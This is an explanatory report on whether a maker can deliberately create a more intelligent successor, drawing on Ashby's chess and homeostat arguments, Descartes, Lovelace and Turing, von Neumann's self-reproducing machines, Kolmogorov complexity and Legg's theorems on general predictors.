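# Can a finite intelligence deliberately create a more intelligent successor?

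## What the question asks

Philosophers have long asked whether a mind of limited ability can deliberately make a mind more intelligent than itself, and engineers have asked it too since the first computers. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In his 1952 paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?*, he said that the designer of a chess machine faces the same problem as a father who plays chess badly and wants his son to become world champion.

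An ordinary player can have a son who becomes a champion, and nobody finds this strange. But if the father teaches the boy every move himself and lets him hear nothing from anyone else, it is hard to see where the extra skill would come from. Whether the father can make the boy the better player therefore depends first on what "better" means, and then on what the father does and what reaches the boy from elsewhere. In this report, the *maker* is whoever or whatever brings the new mind into being, and the *successor* is the new mind, whether it is a child, a pupil or a machine.

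### Better at what, and by what means

Ashby deliberately used "outplay" rather than "beat" in his title. A machine can beat its designer by calculating faster, even if it finds only moves he would have found himself with more time. To outplay him, it has to play with better judgment. The claim that a machine could beat its designer was never very controversial. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) already accepted that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer", and added that a designer who objected could easily weaken its play. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, IBM's Deep Blue could evaluate 200 million positions a second when it won games against the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. A good part of its success came from this speed rather than from better judgment.

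The same doubt applies to much newer systems. Yang (2026), in *Continually self-improving AI*, describes AI systems that improve on what human researchers could do by hand, but concedes that they do it through "quantity over quality", by trying more things. Yang's example of something better is Einstein's theory of gravity. Einstein's equations implied that a universe with matter in it must expand or contract. He believed that the universe was static, so in 1917 he added a term to hold it still. In 1929 Edwin Hubble published measurements of distant galaxies moving away. Einstein had rejected a true implication of his own equations, which shows that a maker can fail to understand what he has made. The equations are not a more intelligent successor, however, because they do not solve problems by themselves.

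The line between speed and judgment is not always clear. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The work reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents running in tandem. Klainerman (2026), a mathematician, grants in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that the result is technically impressive but thinks it teaches little about real fluids. Even if the agents added only speed, a large enough difference in speed changes which problems are within reach, because a person who would need ten thousand lifetimes to solve a problem cannot solve it.

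Whether a successor is more intelligent depends on the range of things it can do as well as how it does them. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than the engineers who built it, but it isn't more intelligent than they are, because it follows a procedure they know and could carry out with a pencil, and it can do almost nothing else. Legg and Hutter (2005), in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, define intelligence as a general ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which a calculator lacks. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned this definition into a formula that adds up an agent's expected success over every environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler environments. They opened that paper by admitting that "nobody really knows what intelligence is", and that the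 difficulty is worst for machines very unlike humans.

Some cases fall in between. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess and Go through *self-play*, playing against copies of itself. Klainerman asks whether it is more intelligent than its engineers because it vastly surpasses them at those games. It judges Go positions much better than they do, but it has a far narrower range of abilities, since the engineers can also write programs, hold a conversation and decide that Go is worth working on. Klainerman particularly emphasizes that last ability, and complains that IQ tests leave out the choice of worthwhile goals and the judgment of when to abandon them.

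A successor can be ahead of its maker on one measure and far behind on another, so calling it "more intelligent" means little until someone names the measure. The question becomes interesting under a demanding definition, where the successor must be able to solve a wider range of problems than its maker, or harder ones, through better judgment and not just greater speed.

### What counts as doing it deliberately

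"Deliberately" covers more than one way of making something. One is *design*, in which the maker specifies the parts of a thing and foresees how they will work. Alan Turing and the economist David Champernowne designed a chess program, Turochamp, in 1948. They wrote all its rules themselves. The player had to go through every possible move and every reply, score each resulting position, and choose the move with the highest score. The program could play a whole game, but poorly.

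A stock-breeder instead decides what he wants, lets the herd produce calves that differ from one another, and breeds from the ones that do best. He does not specify the muscles of a cow or know which genes build them. This is *directed selection*, in which the maker chooses a test and a process of variation, and keeps what passes. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) gives a simpler example, a gardener who picks a sieve and lets it separate the stones from the soil.

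*Blind selection* is variation and survival in which nobody chooses the criterion for survival. Natural selection produced humans from less intelligent ancestors this way, and on the Darwinian account nobody intended it. Evolution is therefore good evidence that greater intelligence can arise from less, but weak evidence that an agent could do this deliberately.

Whether directed selection counts as deliberate making is already a matter of dispute. The breeder intended a better herd and got one, but he could not have drawn a plan of it. A good deal hangs on this. An entry in an online encyclopedia of cybernetics, Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification*, contrasts two chess programmers. The first writes down all the "good" moves, and the resulting program can be no better than its author. The second has the program compute more alternatives and remember its successes and failures,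 and that program can overtake its author. (The verdict on the first program holds for outplaying only. A machine that never forgets a good move may still beat a designer who does.)

Parents are hard to place on this scale. They may intend to have a child and hope for a clever one, but they specify almost nothing about its brain.

### How people make an AI model

A present-day AI model is a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, and a formula that combines them with an input to produce an output. People choose the formula, but a program they write sets the weights. Running that program is called *training*.

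A *language model* takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. At the start of training, the weights are more or less random and the predictions are worthless. The training program takes a passage from an enormous collection of writing, has the model predict the next token, and compares the prediction with the token the writer used. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, which is about 2.3 if that probability was one in ten and about 0.7 if it was one in two. The program then uses calculus to find which way to change each of the billions of weights to lower the penalty, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. It repeats these steps on more text a vast number of times, and the weights end up at values that nobody chose.

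*Reinforcement learning* trains a system without showing it examples of the right answer. The system tries something, a scoring rule returns a reward or a penalty, and the training procedure makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Donald Michie and Roger Chambers built a version out of 304 matchboxes in 1961, because they had no computer. Each box stood for one position in noughts and crosses and contained coloured beads, with a colour for each square. To choose the machine's move, the operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a loss he removed the beads the machine had played, and after a win he added more of the same colours. The machine's play improved, although nobody had given it a strategy. Developers now use reinforcement learning on language models that have already learned from text, rewarding, for example, correct answers to mathematical problems.

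Most of this is closer to breeding than to drawing up a plan, because people set the test but don't specify the result. The comparison is imperfect, since a breeder has to wait for a better calf to be born, whereas a training program uses calculus to find which direction to move in. Klainerman stresses that present systems improve relative to objectives that humans supply, and he does not see what objective could have led a machine to discover calculus or the theory of evolution. Yang also thinks people will keep choosing the objective, and expects the researcher's job to shift "from doing the climbing to choosing the mountain".

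### How many makers, and how many successors

A small group of engineers may build a language model, but its training text is the work of millions of people, most of whom knew more than the engineers about something. The father in Ashby's example also has help once the boy starts to read chess books and lose to strangers. Roger Conant, in his introduction to Ashby's papers, concludes that the true designer of a machine that learns is its explicit designer together with the environment that sends it information. This is sensible, but if the environment counts as part of the maker, a machine could surpass all its engineers without surpassing its maker. It seems clearer to keep the maker separate and to use the term *outside information* for what a successor learns from the world, from results or from other minds rather than from its maker.

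Collaborators make a difference even in pure theory. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) argues that one machine cannot design another more intelligent than itself, on a measure built from what each machine knows. The argument assumes that the designer knows the new machine's full code and knows that the new machine is truthful. If two machines design a third and neither knows all of its code, the argument no longer applies, and the third might be more intelligent than both. This removes one reason to think that collaboration could not work, though it does not prove that it does.

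*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which an AI system helps make a better AI system, which helps make the next. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) identifies the field's fundamental open problem as whether a system of any capability can intentionally invent a more capable one. The paper also reports an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that if each system can make a slightly more capable one, then after enough generations the result is far beyond anything human. The argument depends on the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design successors.

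That assumption may fail even if the improvements never stop. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh points out that a system might improve itself infinitely many times and still remain below some ceiling. If the first improvement adds one unit of ability, the second a half, the third a quarter and so on, the total never reaches two. One can therefore believe that people will build a machine more intelligent than themselves, which is all the question requires, and consistently deny that unlimited growth in intelligence must follow.

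### Where people disagree

Much of the argument relies on analogies. Evolution produced human intelligence without being intelligent itself. Parents raise children who sometimes outdo them. Teachers have pupils who later solve problems the teachers could not. Engineers use one generation of tools to build a better one.

Thinkers have drawn at least five positions from these cases and from more abstract reasoning. The oldest is that a maker must exceed what it makes, because nothing can give what it does not have. The second is Ashby's view that a machine's power of selection can exceed its designer's, since the designer can have it select from random variation that he has never examined. The third is that many makers, over many steps, can do what one maker cannot. The fourth is that people can build a greater successor but cannot fully vouch for it, because a full check would require the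 ability they lack. The fifth likens making a successor to raising a child, and goes back to Turing, who proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. Someone could accept all of these positions except the first.

Evidence can bear on three of the disagreements about this question: how far children surpass their parents and teachers, and how; where a machine gets abilities that its makers lack; and whether AI systems now build better AI systems.

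## The case that a maker must be greater than what it makes

The oldest of the five positions starts from the premise that nothing can give what it does not have. A teacher who knows no Greek, for example, cannot teach it. If intelligence works the same way, a maker cannot give a successor more of it than the maker has. People have defended this conclusion with different arguments, about causes, orders, construction and information, and a good reply to one may not answer another.

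### Causes and their effects

René Descartes stated this idea as a law in *Meditations* (1641). He argued that the total cause of a thing must contain at least as much reality as the thing itself, since any extra reality in the effect would have to come from nothing. For Descartes, reality comes in degrees. A shape has less reality than the object it belongs to, because it cannot exist without the object, and a finite object has less than God, who depends on nothing else. A cause can contain a feature of its effect either by having the same feature, as a fire that heats a pan is itself hot, or by having something higher that can produce it, as God can create a stone without being a stone.

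Descartes used the law in a proof that God exists. He found in his own mind the idea of an infinitely perfect being, and argued that a finite mind could not be the source of such an idea. The lecture notes *Descartes, Meditations IIIa* compare this sort of argument to inferring from a postcard's Amsterdam postmark that the friend who sent it is in Amsterdam.

Descartes also applied the law to machines. In *Objections to the Meditations and Descartes's Replies*, he considers a man who has an idea for a very ingenious machine. The ingenuity must have come from somewhere. Perhaps the man has seen such a machine, has studied mechanics, or is clever enough to invent it unaided. These are reasonable explanations, though the first two rely on outside information.

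The Second Objections, which Marin Mersenne gathered from several theologians and philosophers, contain a counterexample. The objectors said that flies and plants come from lifeless sun, rain and earth, although life is nobler than anything lifeless. Descartes replied that either animals without reason have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack, or they got it from some further source, so sun, rain and earth are not their total cause. He thought it irrational to doubt an evident principle merely because one cannot name the missing cause.

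Descartes was right to suspect that something was missing from the example of the flies, since flies come from the eggs of other flies. Human beings would be a better example for a modern objector, because their distant ancestors had no intelligence. Descartes could still answer that those ancestors were not the total cause, because their surroundings also shaped their descendants. But then the law no longer rules out building a greater successor. The total cause of Ashby's young champion includes much more than his father, so the law would not limit how far the boy can surpass him.

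It is also unclear whether the law applies to differences in intelligence. On Descartes's scale, a dull mind and a brilliant one have the same degree of reality because both are finite thinking things. To conclude that a finite mind cannot create a more intelligent one, one has to add that ability is itself a kind of reality that the cause must already have, which is the point in dispute. Allowing the cause to have it in some "higher" form doesn't help much. If that only means that the cause has the power to produce the effect, then every cause meets the requirement, including a bad chess player who raises a champion.

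### Doing only what the programmer orders

In 1843, the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine could not originate anything but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She said it could follow a piece of mathematics but not anticipate any mathematical truth.

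A serious argument for this view is that a program consists of steps somebody wrote. If the programmer does not know how to solve a problem, he cannot write down the steps that solve it, and the machine cannot carry out steps that nobody wrote. The machine may still be quicker and more careful than he is. Lovelace cited about 295 numbers that astronomers had worked out to describe irregularities in the moon's motion. The astronomers agreed exactly on only 101 of them, and disagreed about whether 14 were positive or negative. An engine would eliminate the calculation errors. In Ashby's terms, she could accept that the engine would beat its designer by making fewer mistakes and still deny that it could outplay him.

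Replying to Lovelace a century later, Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had no evidence of machines that think for themselves, which is different from having evidence against them. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so if any digital machine could originate something, the engine could too, given enough storage and speed and a program to imitate that machine.

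Turing then considered the claim that a machine can never take its makers by surprise. He said that machines often surprised him, largely because he did his own calculations hurriedly and carelessly. He thought the claim rested on a fallacy, especially common among philosophers and mathematicians, that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. If that were true, working out consequences would add nothing, but people can know the rules of chess without knowing the best move in every position.

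Turing had a small program running on the computer at Manchester that used 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its reply to a number they had not tried. The program shows that a little code can baffle an observer, but this is not enough to show intelligence, since a roulette wheel is also hard to predict.

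Turing gives a simpler and more useful example in the same paper, which is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A programmer who does not know the answer can order the machine to test each number in turn, starting at 51, and stop when one works. The machine stops at 81, since eight and one make nine and nine squared is 81. The programmer knew how to order the search and how to recognise a solution, but not what the solution was. Lovelace's remark is true of the steps a machine carries out, but it does not follow that the programmer already knows their result.

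A machine can reliably solve problems that its maker cannot, even if the programmer who thought of the search may still deserve the credit. The real weakness of the example is that anyone could find 81 with a pencil in a few minutes, so the machine has gained only speed. Whether instructing a machine to search can also give it better judgment depends on what it searches through and how, and Turing's reply leaves that open.

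Turing used two comparisons to describe how a machine might do more than follow orders. A machine that merely follows orders responds to an idea as a piano string responds to a hammer, sounding and then falling silent. In an atomic pile above a critical size, one entering neutron sets off more and more others. Turing thought that most human minds are below the critical size for ideas and a small number are above it, and he asked whether a machine could be made to join them. He admitted that such comparisons were "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than arguments. He also observed that the teacher of a machine that learns will often have little idea what is going on inside it, which makes it odd to insist that the machine can only do what the teacher knows how to order.

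### Machines that build machines

The mathematician John von Neumann stated the negative answer more precisely, then found a way around it. In lectures from 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), he described two ideas that each seem obvious but contradict each other.

One argument comes from factories, where a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. In general, a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of the second machine and the means to carry out that description, so it seems to need everything the product has and something more. Making looks *degenerative*, in von Neumann's word, because each product is simpler than its maker, and a line of machines that build machines should get simpler until the last one can build nothing.

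The other thought comes from living things. Animals produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become far more complicated than the first organisms. By "complicated" von Neumann meant able to do difficult and involved things, not intricate in shape. This is closer to what people mean by ability, although he admitted that he could not yet define or measure complication properly.

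To see which thought was right, he imagined a machine floating in a large container among an unlimited supply of parts. The parts come in about a dozen kinds, including rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, switches like very simple nerve cells, and devices that weld parts together or cut them apart. The choice of parts matters because if one part could do everything a living organism does, there would be nothing left to explain, and if the parts were single atoms, the problem would become one of physics. The machine picks up parts as they drift past, identifies them and puts them together.

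It works from a description, which is itself a long chain of girders. A small side piece at a joint stands for a one, and a joint without one stands for a zero. Any machine X has a description of this kind, written φ(X).

Von Neumann then needed three devices:

- A, the constructor, takes any chain φ(X), follows it as a list of instructions, and builds X. It uses up the chain as it goes.
- B, the copier, takes any chain and produces two copies of it, without following the instructions.
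- C, the control, switches the other two on in the right order, and ties the results together.

Von Neumann acknowledged that neither the constructor A nor the copier B refutes on its own the idea that making is degenerative. A can build X only from a description already as complicated as X, and two copies of a description are no more complicated than one. But when the whole machine, A + B + C, receives a chain φ(X) describing X, the control C has B make two copies of the chain. C then has A build X from one copy, attaches the other copy to X, and releases the pair. The product is X + φ(X), a machine carrying its own description.

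Nothing in this procedure depends on what X is, so X can be the machine A + B + C. If the chain describes that machine, then

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

The product is a complete copy, and it can copy itself in turn. This isn't circular, because von Neumann specified A, B and C to work for any X before he chose this particular X.

The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as something to copy. If it had to build everything in its offspring by following instructions, including the offspring's own chain, the chain would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of that description, and so on forever. The copier avoids this because it duplicates the chain without interpreting it, so the chain only has to describe A, B and C. Rocha (2025) points out in *Von Neumann and Natural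 Selection* that cells do the same two things with DNA, translating genes into proteins and separately copying the DNA for the next generation. Von Neumann worked out this scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

So far the offspring only equals its parent. To get more, von Neumann added a device D, which can be anything and plays no part in reproduction. A machine A + B + C with the chain φ(A + B + C + D) builds a machine that has a D, although the parent had none. A defender of the negative answer can fairly object that the parent carried a description of D all along, and that somebody had to write it.

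This is harder to say about a chain that changes by accident. A change in the part of the chain that describes A, B or C will usually make the offspring sterile. A change in the part that describes D gives the offspring a slightly different device, D′, which it passes on, because the copier duplicates the altered chain as faithfully as it would have duplicated the original. Suppose the chain contains an instruction to fit a certain number of switches into D, and gives the number in binary as 011, which is three. A stray side piece sticks to the chain and changes the number to 111, which is seven. The offspring's device then has seven switches instead of three, and so do the devices of all its descendants. The offspring is more complicated than its parent by the crudest measure that von Neumann considered, the number of parts. Neither the parent nor anybody else had a description of the new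 machine before the accident.

Von Neumann concluded that a machine is limited to making simpler machines only if it falls below some minimum level of complication. Above that level, it can build machines as complicated as itself or more so, and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that the minimum was millions of parts but had no good estimate.

According to the chapter *From Idea to Reality*, from a history of self-reproducing machines, von Neumann later worked out a detailed version of the design on a grid of square cells, where one machine and its chain would take up about 200,000 cells. Nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995. The design does not cover fuel, repair, or how the first such machine could come about.

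In *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* (2000), the artificial life researcher Barry McMullin credits von Neumann with showing that small heritable changes can in principle connect simple machines to arbitrarily complicated ones. But the possibility of such changes does not mean they will happen. The machines are so fragile that almost any disturbance would wreck them, and nothing guarantees that the more complicated descendants would survive better than the others. Von Neumann himself claimed to be able to show that machines can build and reproduce other machines, but he thought the question of whether they could evolve towards greater efficiency still needed a clearer formulation.

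Rocha thinks that people who complain about fragility confuse the theory with its implementations. The versions run so far are brittle because they use computer languages in which a small change usually breaks the program. Living cells follow the same scheme but are robust, partly because the genetic code is redundant, with 64 three-letter "words" for 20 amino acids. This is a good answer to the charge that the scheme could never work, but it doesn't address McMullin's distinction between a possible path and a likely one.

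A later paper, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, makes the idea of a threshold precise. It assigns each reproducing thing a "generation rank" and proves that in most cases the rank falls from parent to offspring and never recovers. This decline can be avoided if and only if the parent's rank reaches a certain threshold. From this the paper derives a minimum amount of information that a description must supply for descendants to keep their parent's ability to reproduce. Von Neumann's picture of decline therefore holds for most makers, but not for those that meet the threshold. However, generation rank measures the capacity to have offspring, which can be high without intelligence, as it is in bacteria.

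Von Neumann's machine is a counterexample to the claim that a maker must always be more complicated than its product. It is much less useful to someone who wants to make a greater successor on purpose, because the improvement in his example is accidental. But it does show a mistake in the factory argument. A maker may have to contain a description of what it makes, but it doesn't have to understand that description. The copier duplicates instructions without interpreting them, and parents pass on genes they have never read.

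### How much a program can add

Another version of the argument uses a measure of information and has a theorem to support it. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string on some fixed general-purpose computer. A string of a million zeros has a very low complexity, because a short program can print zero a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because usually no program much shorter than the list of tosses can print it. Switching to a different computer changes these values by at most a fixed amount.

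Now suppose that a program p takes an input x and prints a result y. Then

K(y) ≤ K(p) + K(x) + c,

where c is a small constant that does not depend on p, x or y. The proof takes one line. "Run p on x" is itself a way of printing y, so the shortest way of printing y cannot be much longer than the program and the input together.

A program that receives nothing from outside cannot produce a successor much more complex than itself, however long it runs. This looks like a clearer version of Descartes's law. If intelligence is a matter of complexity, the result also seems to prove that a finite intelligence cannot deliberately create a more intelligent successor.

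Chess endgames show what is wrong with the last assumption. Seven particular pieces, such as a king, queen and pawn against a king, rook, bishop and knight, can be placed on the board's 64 squares in at most 64⁷ ways. Either side may be to move, so there are at most about 8.8 trillion positions. A program can work out perfect play for all of them as follows.

1. List every legal position, and mark those in which the player to move is already checkmated as lost.
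2. Mark a position as won if the player to move has some move that leads to a position marked as lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position marked as won for the opponent.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until no new marks appear. Every position still unmarked is a draw.

Captures and promotions lead to positions with different pieces, so the program has to solve those first by the same method. If it also records the round in which each mark appeared, it can play the quickest win from any winning position. Some wins with seven pieces take more than 500 moves against the best defence. No human has mastered these endings, and strong players who look through the moves often see no plan in them.

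The program needs the rules of chess and the four steps above. Suppose it fills four pages of code, or about 100,000 bits. The finished table has trillions of entries, but its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 100,000 bits, because those four pages are enough to print it. The bound holds, but the programmer may be a weak player who would lose to the table from almost any position where losing is possible. The computation has added no complexity, but it has worked out consequences that nobody knew, as Turing said it could. Lovelace had come across the same thing on a small scale when she found that 25 instruction cards would be enough for the engine to calculate the Bernoulli numbers, an endless series of fractions, one after another.

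Complexity without ability is just as easy to find. A trillion coin tosses are far more complex than the endgame table and can't play chess. Descriptive complexity and ability are different things, and a limit on the first is not automatically a limit on the second. (The table is far too narrow to count as a more intelligent successor, of course.)

### Does general ability need complexity?

Those who answer no can make a stronger case by conceding that a simple program may be excellent at chess endings but arguing that general intelligence requires complexity. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), by Shane Legg, whose definition of intelligence appeared earlier, proves a theorem to this effect.

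Legg considers programs that predict endless sequences of zeros and ones. A predictor reads the beginning of a sequence, predicts the next symbol, then reads the actual symbol and predicts the one after it. It "learns to predict" the sequence if after some point it makes no more mistakes. Legg allows the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, and considers only sequences that some program can generate. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

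He first shows that every predictor fails on some sequence. Given a predictor p, one can write a program that runs p and outputs the opposite of each prediction, so p is wrong every time on the resulting sequence. The program consists of p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence.

The main result is that powerful general predictors must be complex. Suppose that p can learn to predict every sequence of complexity up to n. The sequence that p cannot learn to predict must then have a complexity greater than n. But that sequence is at most slightly more complex than p, so p must have a complexity of at least about n. Legg points out that the same is true of programs that learn to act for rewards, because they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

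Together with the Kolmogorov bound, this result provides the best mathematical argument for the negative answer. A maker with a complexity of a billion bits and no outside information cannot produce a predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to two billion bits. Unlike the simple appeal to complexity, this argument sets a limit on something that deserves to be called general ability.

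The theorem's limit depends on the maker's complexity, not its ability, and the two can differ widely. A person's brain holds an enormous amount of information, much of it about things like faces and songs, but the same person is rather poor at predicting arbitrary sequences. The theorem does not prevent such a maker from producing a successor that is simpler overall and predicts much better. Legg proves that there are predictors that can learn every sequence up to complexity n and are only slightly more complex than n. His proof does not show how to build them, because each one must contain a number that no general procedure can calculate.

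The theorem is also about learning *every* sequence up to a certain complexity. A very simple predictor can still learn some enormously complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses zero learns any sequence that starts with a billion random symbols and then continues with zeros forever.

More importantly, only sequences that are practically impossible to compute force a predictor to be complex. Legg considers all the sequences that some program can generate within a generous time limit, where beyond some point it always takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth symbol. One short, fixed program learns to predict every one of these sequences. Given n symbols, it runs all programs up to n bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and uses the first one whose output matches those symbols to predict the next. If the patterns that matter in the world fall within that limit, a maker doesn't need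 to be complex to write a predictor that would eventually learn them all.

Nobody could use this program, because after only 100 symbols it would need something like 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess. In practice, good predictors differ from bad ones in how quickly they learn and how little computation they need. Legg's theorem covers neither, because it assumes unlimited time and data. Legg says that a more realistic theory would have to restrict the predictors as well as the sequences, and that the analysis would be much harder.

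Legg also shows that, in any consistent system of mathematical axioms, no predictor above a certain level of power can be proved to learn all the sequences it does in fact learn. For reasonable choices of the system, he puts this level at a complexity of around 1,000 bits, which is not high. A designer who accepts only what he can prove would have to reject such a predictor even if he were given one. Legg infers that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

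## The case that selection can exceed the selector

A designer who cannot prove that a successor is better can still test it. Ashby based his answer to the negative case on this kind of directed selection, which does not require the maker to know in advance what a better mind would be like.

### Intelligence as choosing well

Ashby began *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* with the limits of the human mind. Intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200, so he saw little point in waiting for a genius to solve the problems of a modern economy. The Romans had faced a similar shortage of physical strength. They might have tried to breed stronger slaves, but what eventually changed engineering was the steam engine, which drew on power from outside the human body. By the 1950s a workman might control a thousand horsepower while his own muscles supplied about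 a tenth of one. Ashby remarked that an "intelligence-amplifier" with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. (Nobody should take the figure literally, since an IQ score ranks a person against other people and is not a quantity that one can multiply.)

Ashby wanted to amplify intelligence, which he said consists of appropriate selection. His example is the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has 13 symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50 signs, there are 50¹³ possible strings of that length, or about 2⁷³. A child who doodles for long enough will write the equation by accident. The movements of air molecules will also produce it, if a left turn after a collision counts as a zero and a right turn as a one. Ashby calculated that this happens more than a hundred thousand times a second in each cubic centimetre of air.

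A child who writes a correct sum is not a mathematician if he would just as readily write a wrong one. As he learns mathematics he produces less, because he stops writing the false sums. Ashby thought people should admire geniuses for how well they discard bad combinations, rather than for generating new ones, which even a kaleidoscope can do.

This account seems to leave out the invention of new concepts, which can be worth more than a long search through old ones. Ashby could reply that a new concept is also a string of symbols, so it is already among the possibilities. That is correct, but the set of possibilities is then enormous, and most of the difficulty is in searching it.

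### The stoker and the secretary

Ashby next considered a critic who says that a selecting device can do no more than its designer can, because it can select only what he made it to select. He compared this critic to a medieval engineer who knows about levers and pulleys and concludes that no machine can multiply a man's power, because no machine gives out more work than the man puts in.

A stoker keeps a whole factory moving by shovelling coal into a furnace. He first lifts the coal, using only the energy his muscles supply. The burning coal then supplies the energy to make steam and turn the wheels. Energy is conserved in both stages, but the stoker's small effort releases a much larger amount.

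Ashby wanted to do the same with selection, which he measured in bits. Choosing one of N equally available things is a selection of log₂ N bits. Suppose a man needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000 numbers, which is a 15.6-bit selection. This is *selection amplification*, in which a small selection by the designer starts a process that makes a much larger selection.

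The example shows that the amounts can differ, but it shows no gain in judgment. The secretary knows no more about plumbers than her employer does, and she relies on a directory that other people compiled. A garden sieve that sorts a million pebbles may make a million bits of selection without any intelligence. Ashby had doubts while he was developing the idea. The index to *Volume 18 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, his private notebook for 1953 and 1954, contains the entry "Amplifier works by robbery". That description fits the stoker, whose extra power comes from the coal. The same index records Ashby first denying that his best-known machine amplifies, then contradicting himself in 1954.

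That machine, the homeostat, had four connected boxes of electrical parts, each with a needle, and the boxes acted on one another. Ashby wanted all four needles to rest stably at the centre. A bystander could set the connections in any way. If the needles drifted away, the machine kept replacing its internal settings with new ones from a table of random numbers until the needles settled. Ashby had chosen only the condition the needles had to meet and the way the machine tried new settings. He had not worked out which of the about 300,000 combinations of settings would succeed with which connections.

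He also gave a general proof that such a machine cannot settle on a wrong answer. If a testing device disturbs the rest of the system whenever the condition fails, any state that lasts must meet the condition. Ashby concluded from this that systems of this kind "are not bounded by the powers of their designers". But the proof does not guarantee that the system will settle within a human lifetime, or at all.

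### Where better moves come from

Ashby had already applied the idea to chess in 1952. A machine that judges positions exactly as its designer does will choose the same moves, and if the designer copies in a stronger player's judgments, the extra skill comes from that player. Ashby argued that moves better than the designer's must therefore come from random variation, which the machine keeps or drops according to the results.

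A designer might write a chess program that scores a position by giving one point for a pawn, three for a knight, nine for a queen and half a point for a well-protected king. The program makes random changes to these numbers, plays some games with each version, and keeps the version that wins most. If the designer has always underrated the king's safety, a version that gives it two points may well win more games. The program would then weigh the king's safety more accurately than its designer does.

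Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked with von Neumann on an early computer, objected that randomness adds no information. He was right about randomness on its own. A list of coin tosses contains no information about chess, and a machine that changed its scoring rule at random and kept every change would play worse and worse.

The information comes from the games, and none of it from the random changes. A game can end in a win, a draw or a loss, so its result supplies at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. Picking the best of 1,024 random scoring rules takes ten bits, so no method can do it reliably in fewer than seven games. In practice it takes far more, because a bad rule sometimes wins by luck. In a later paper, *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby wrote that brains and computers can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information, a point on which he and Bigelow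 agree.

Random variation merely supplies options that the designer would not have thought of. It does not need to be truly random. The homeostat's settings came from a printed table, and a chess machine that tried every scoring rule in numerical order would eventually find the good ones too.

The results need not come from outside either. If the machine plays against itself, they follow from its own program and the rules of chess. The designer knows both but not all their consequences, and the machine finds some of these by playing. With a problem like running an economy, nobody knows the rules well enough, so the machine has to get its results from the world. Programs have since outplayed their designers at several games in roughly the way Ashby expected.

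Ashby's 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?*, connects its question with an old argument for the existence of God. The argument is that a watch is too well arranged to be an accident and must have had a maker, and that living things, which are much better arranged, must have had one too. Conant explains that this "argument from design" depends on a premise that seemed self-evident, that a machine cannot exhibit more design than its designer put into it. Ashby answered that it can, if the designer lets it use information from its own experience. His answer removes the premise, though it does not show that there is no God, since a believer can say that God also made the world that supplies the information. Anyone who denies that an intelligence can create a more intelligent successor needs the same premise.

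### The cost of the search

Even if the noise contains every possible answer, finding a good one could take too long. Ashby devoted the second half of his 1956 paper to this problem.

He imagined a problem with 1,000 components, such as the settings for an economy, and 100 options for each. If options can be tested only in complete combinations, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, combinations to search. At one trial a second, this would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years. A device that tested a million combinations every microsecond would still need about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years. But if each component can be tested separately, the search takes only 1,000 × 100, or 100,000, trials. At one a second, they would take a little over a day.

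A thief trying to open a combination lock with three dials of ten digits may have to try 1,000 combinations if the lock gives no sign until all three digits are right. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, he needs at most 30 trials, because he can find each digit separately. Similarly, the number of trials selection needs depends mostly on whether a problem gives feedback on partly correct solutions.

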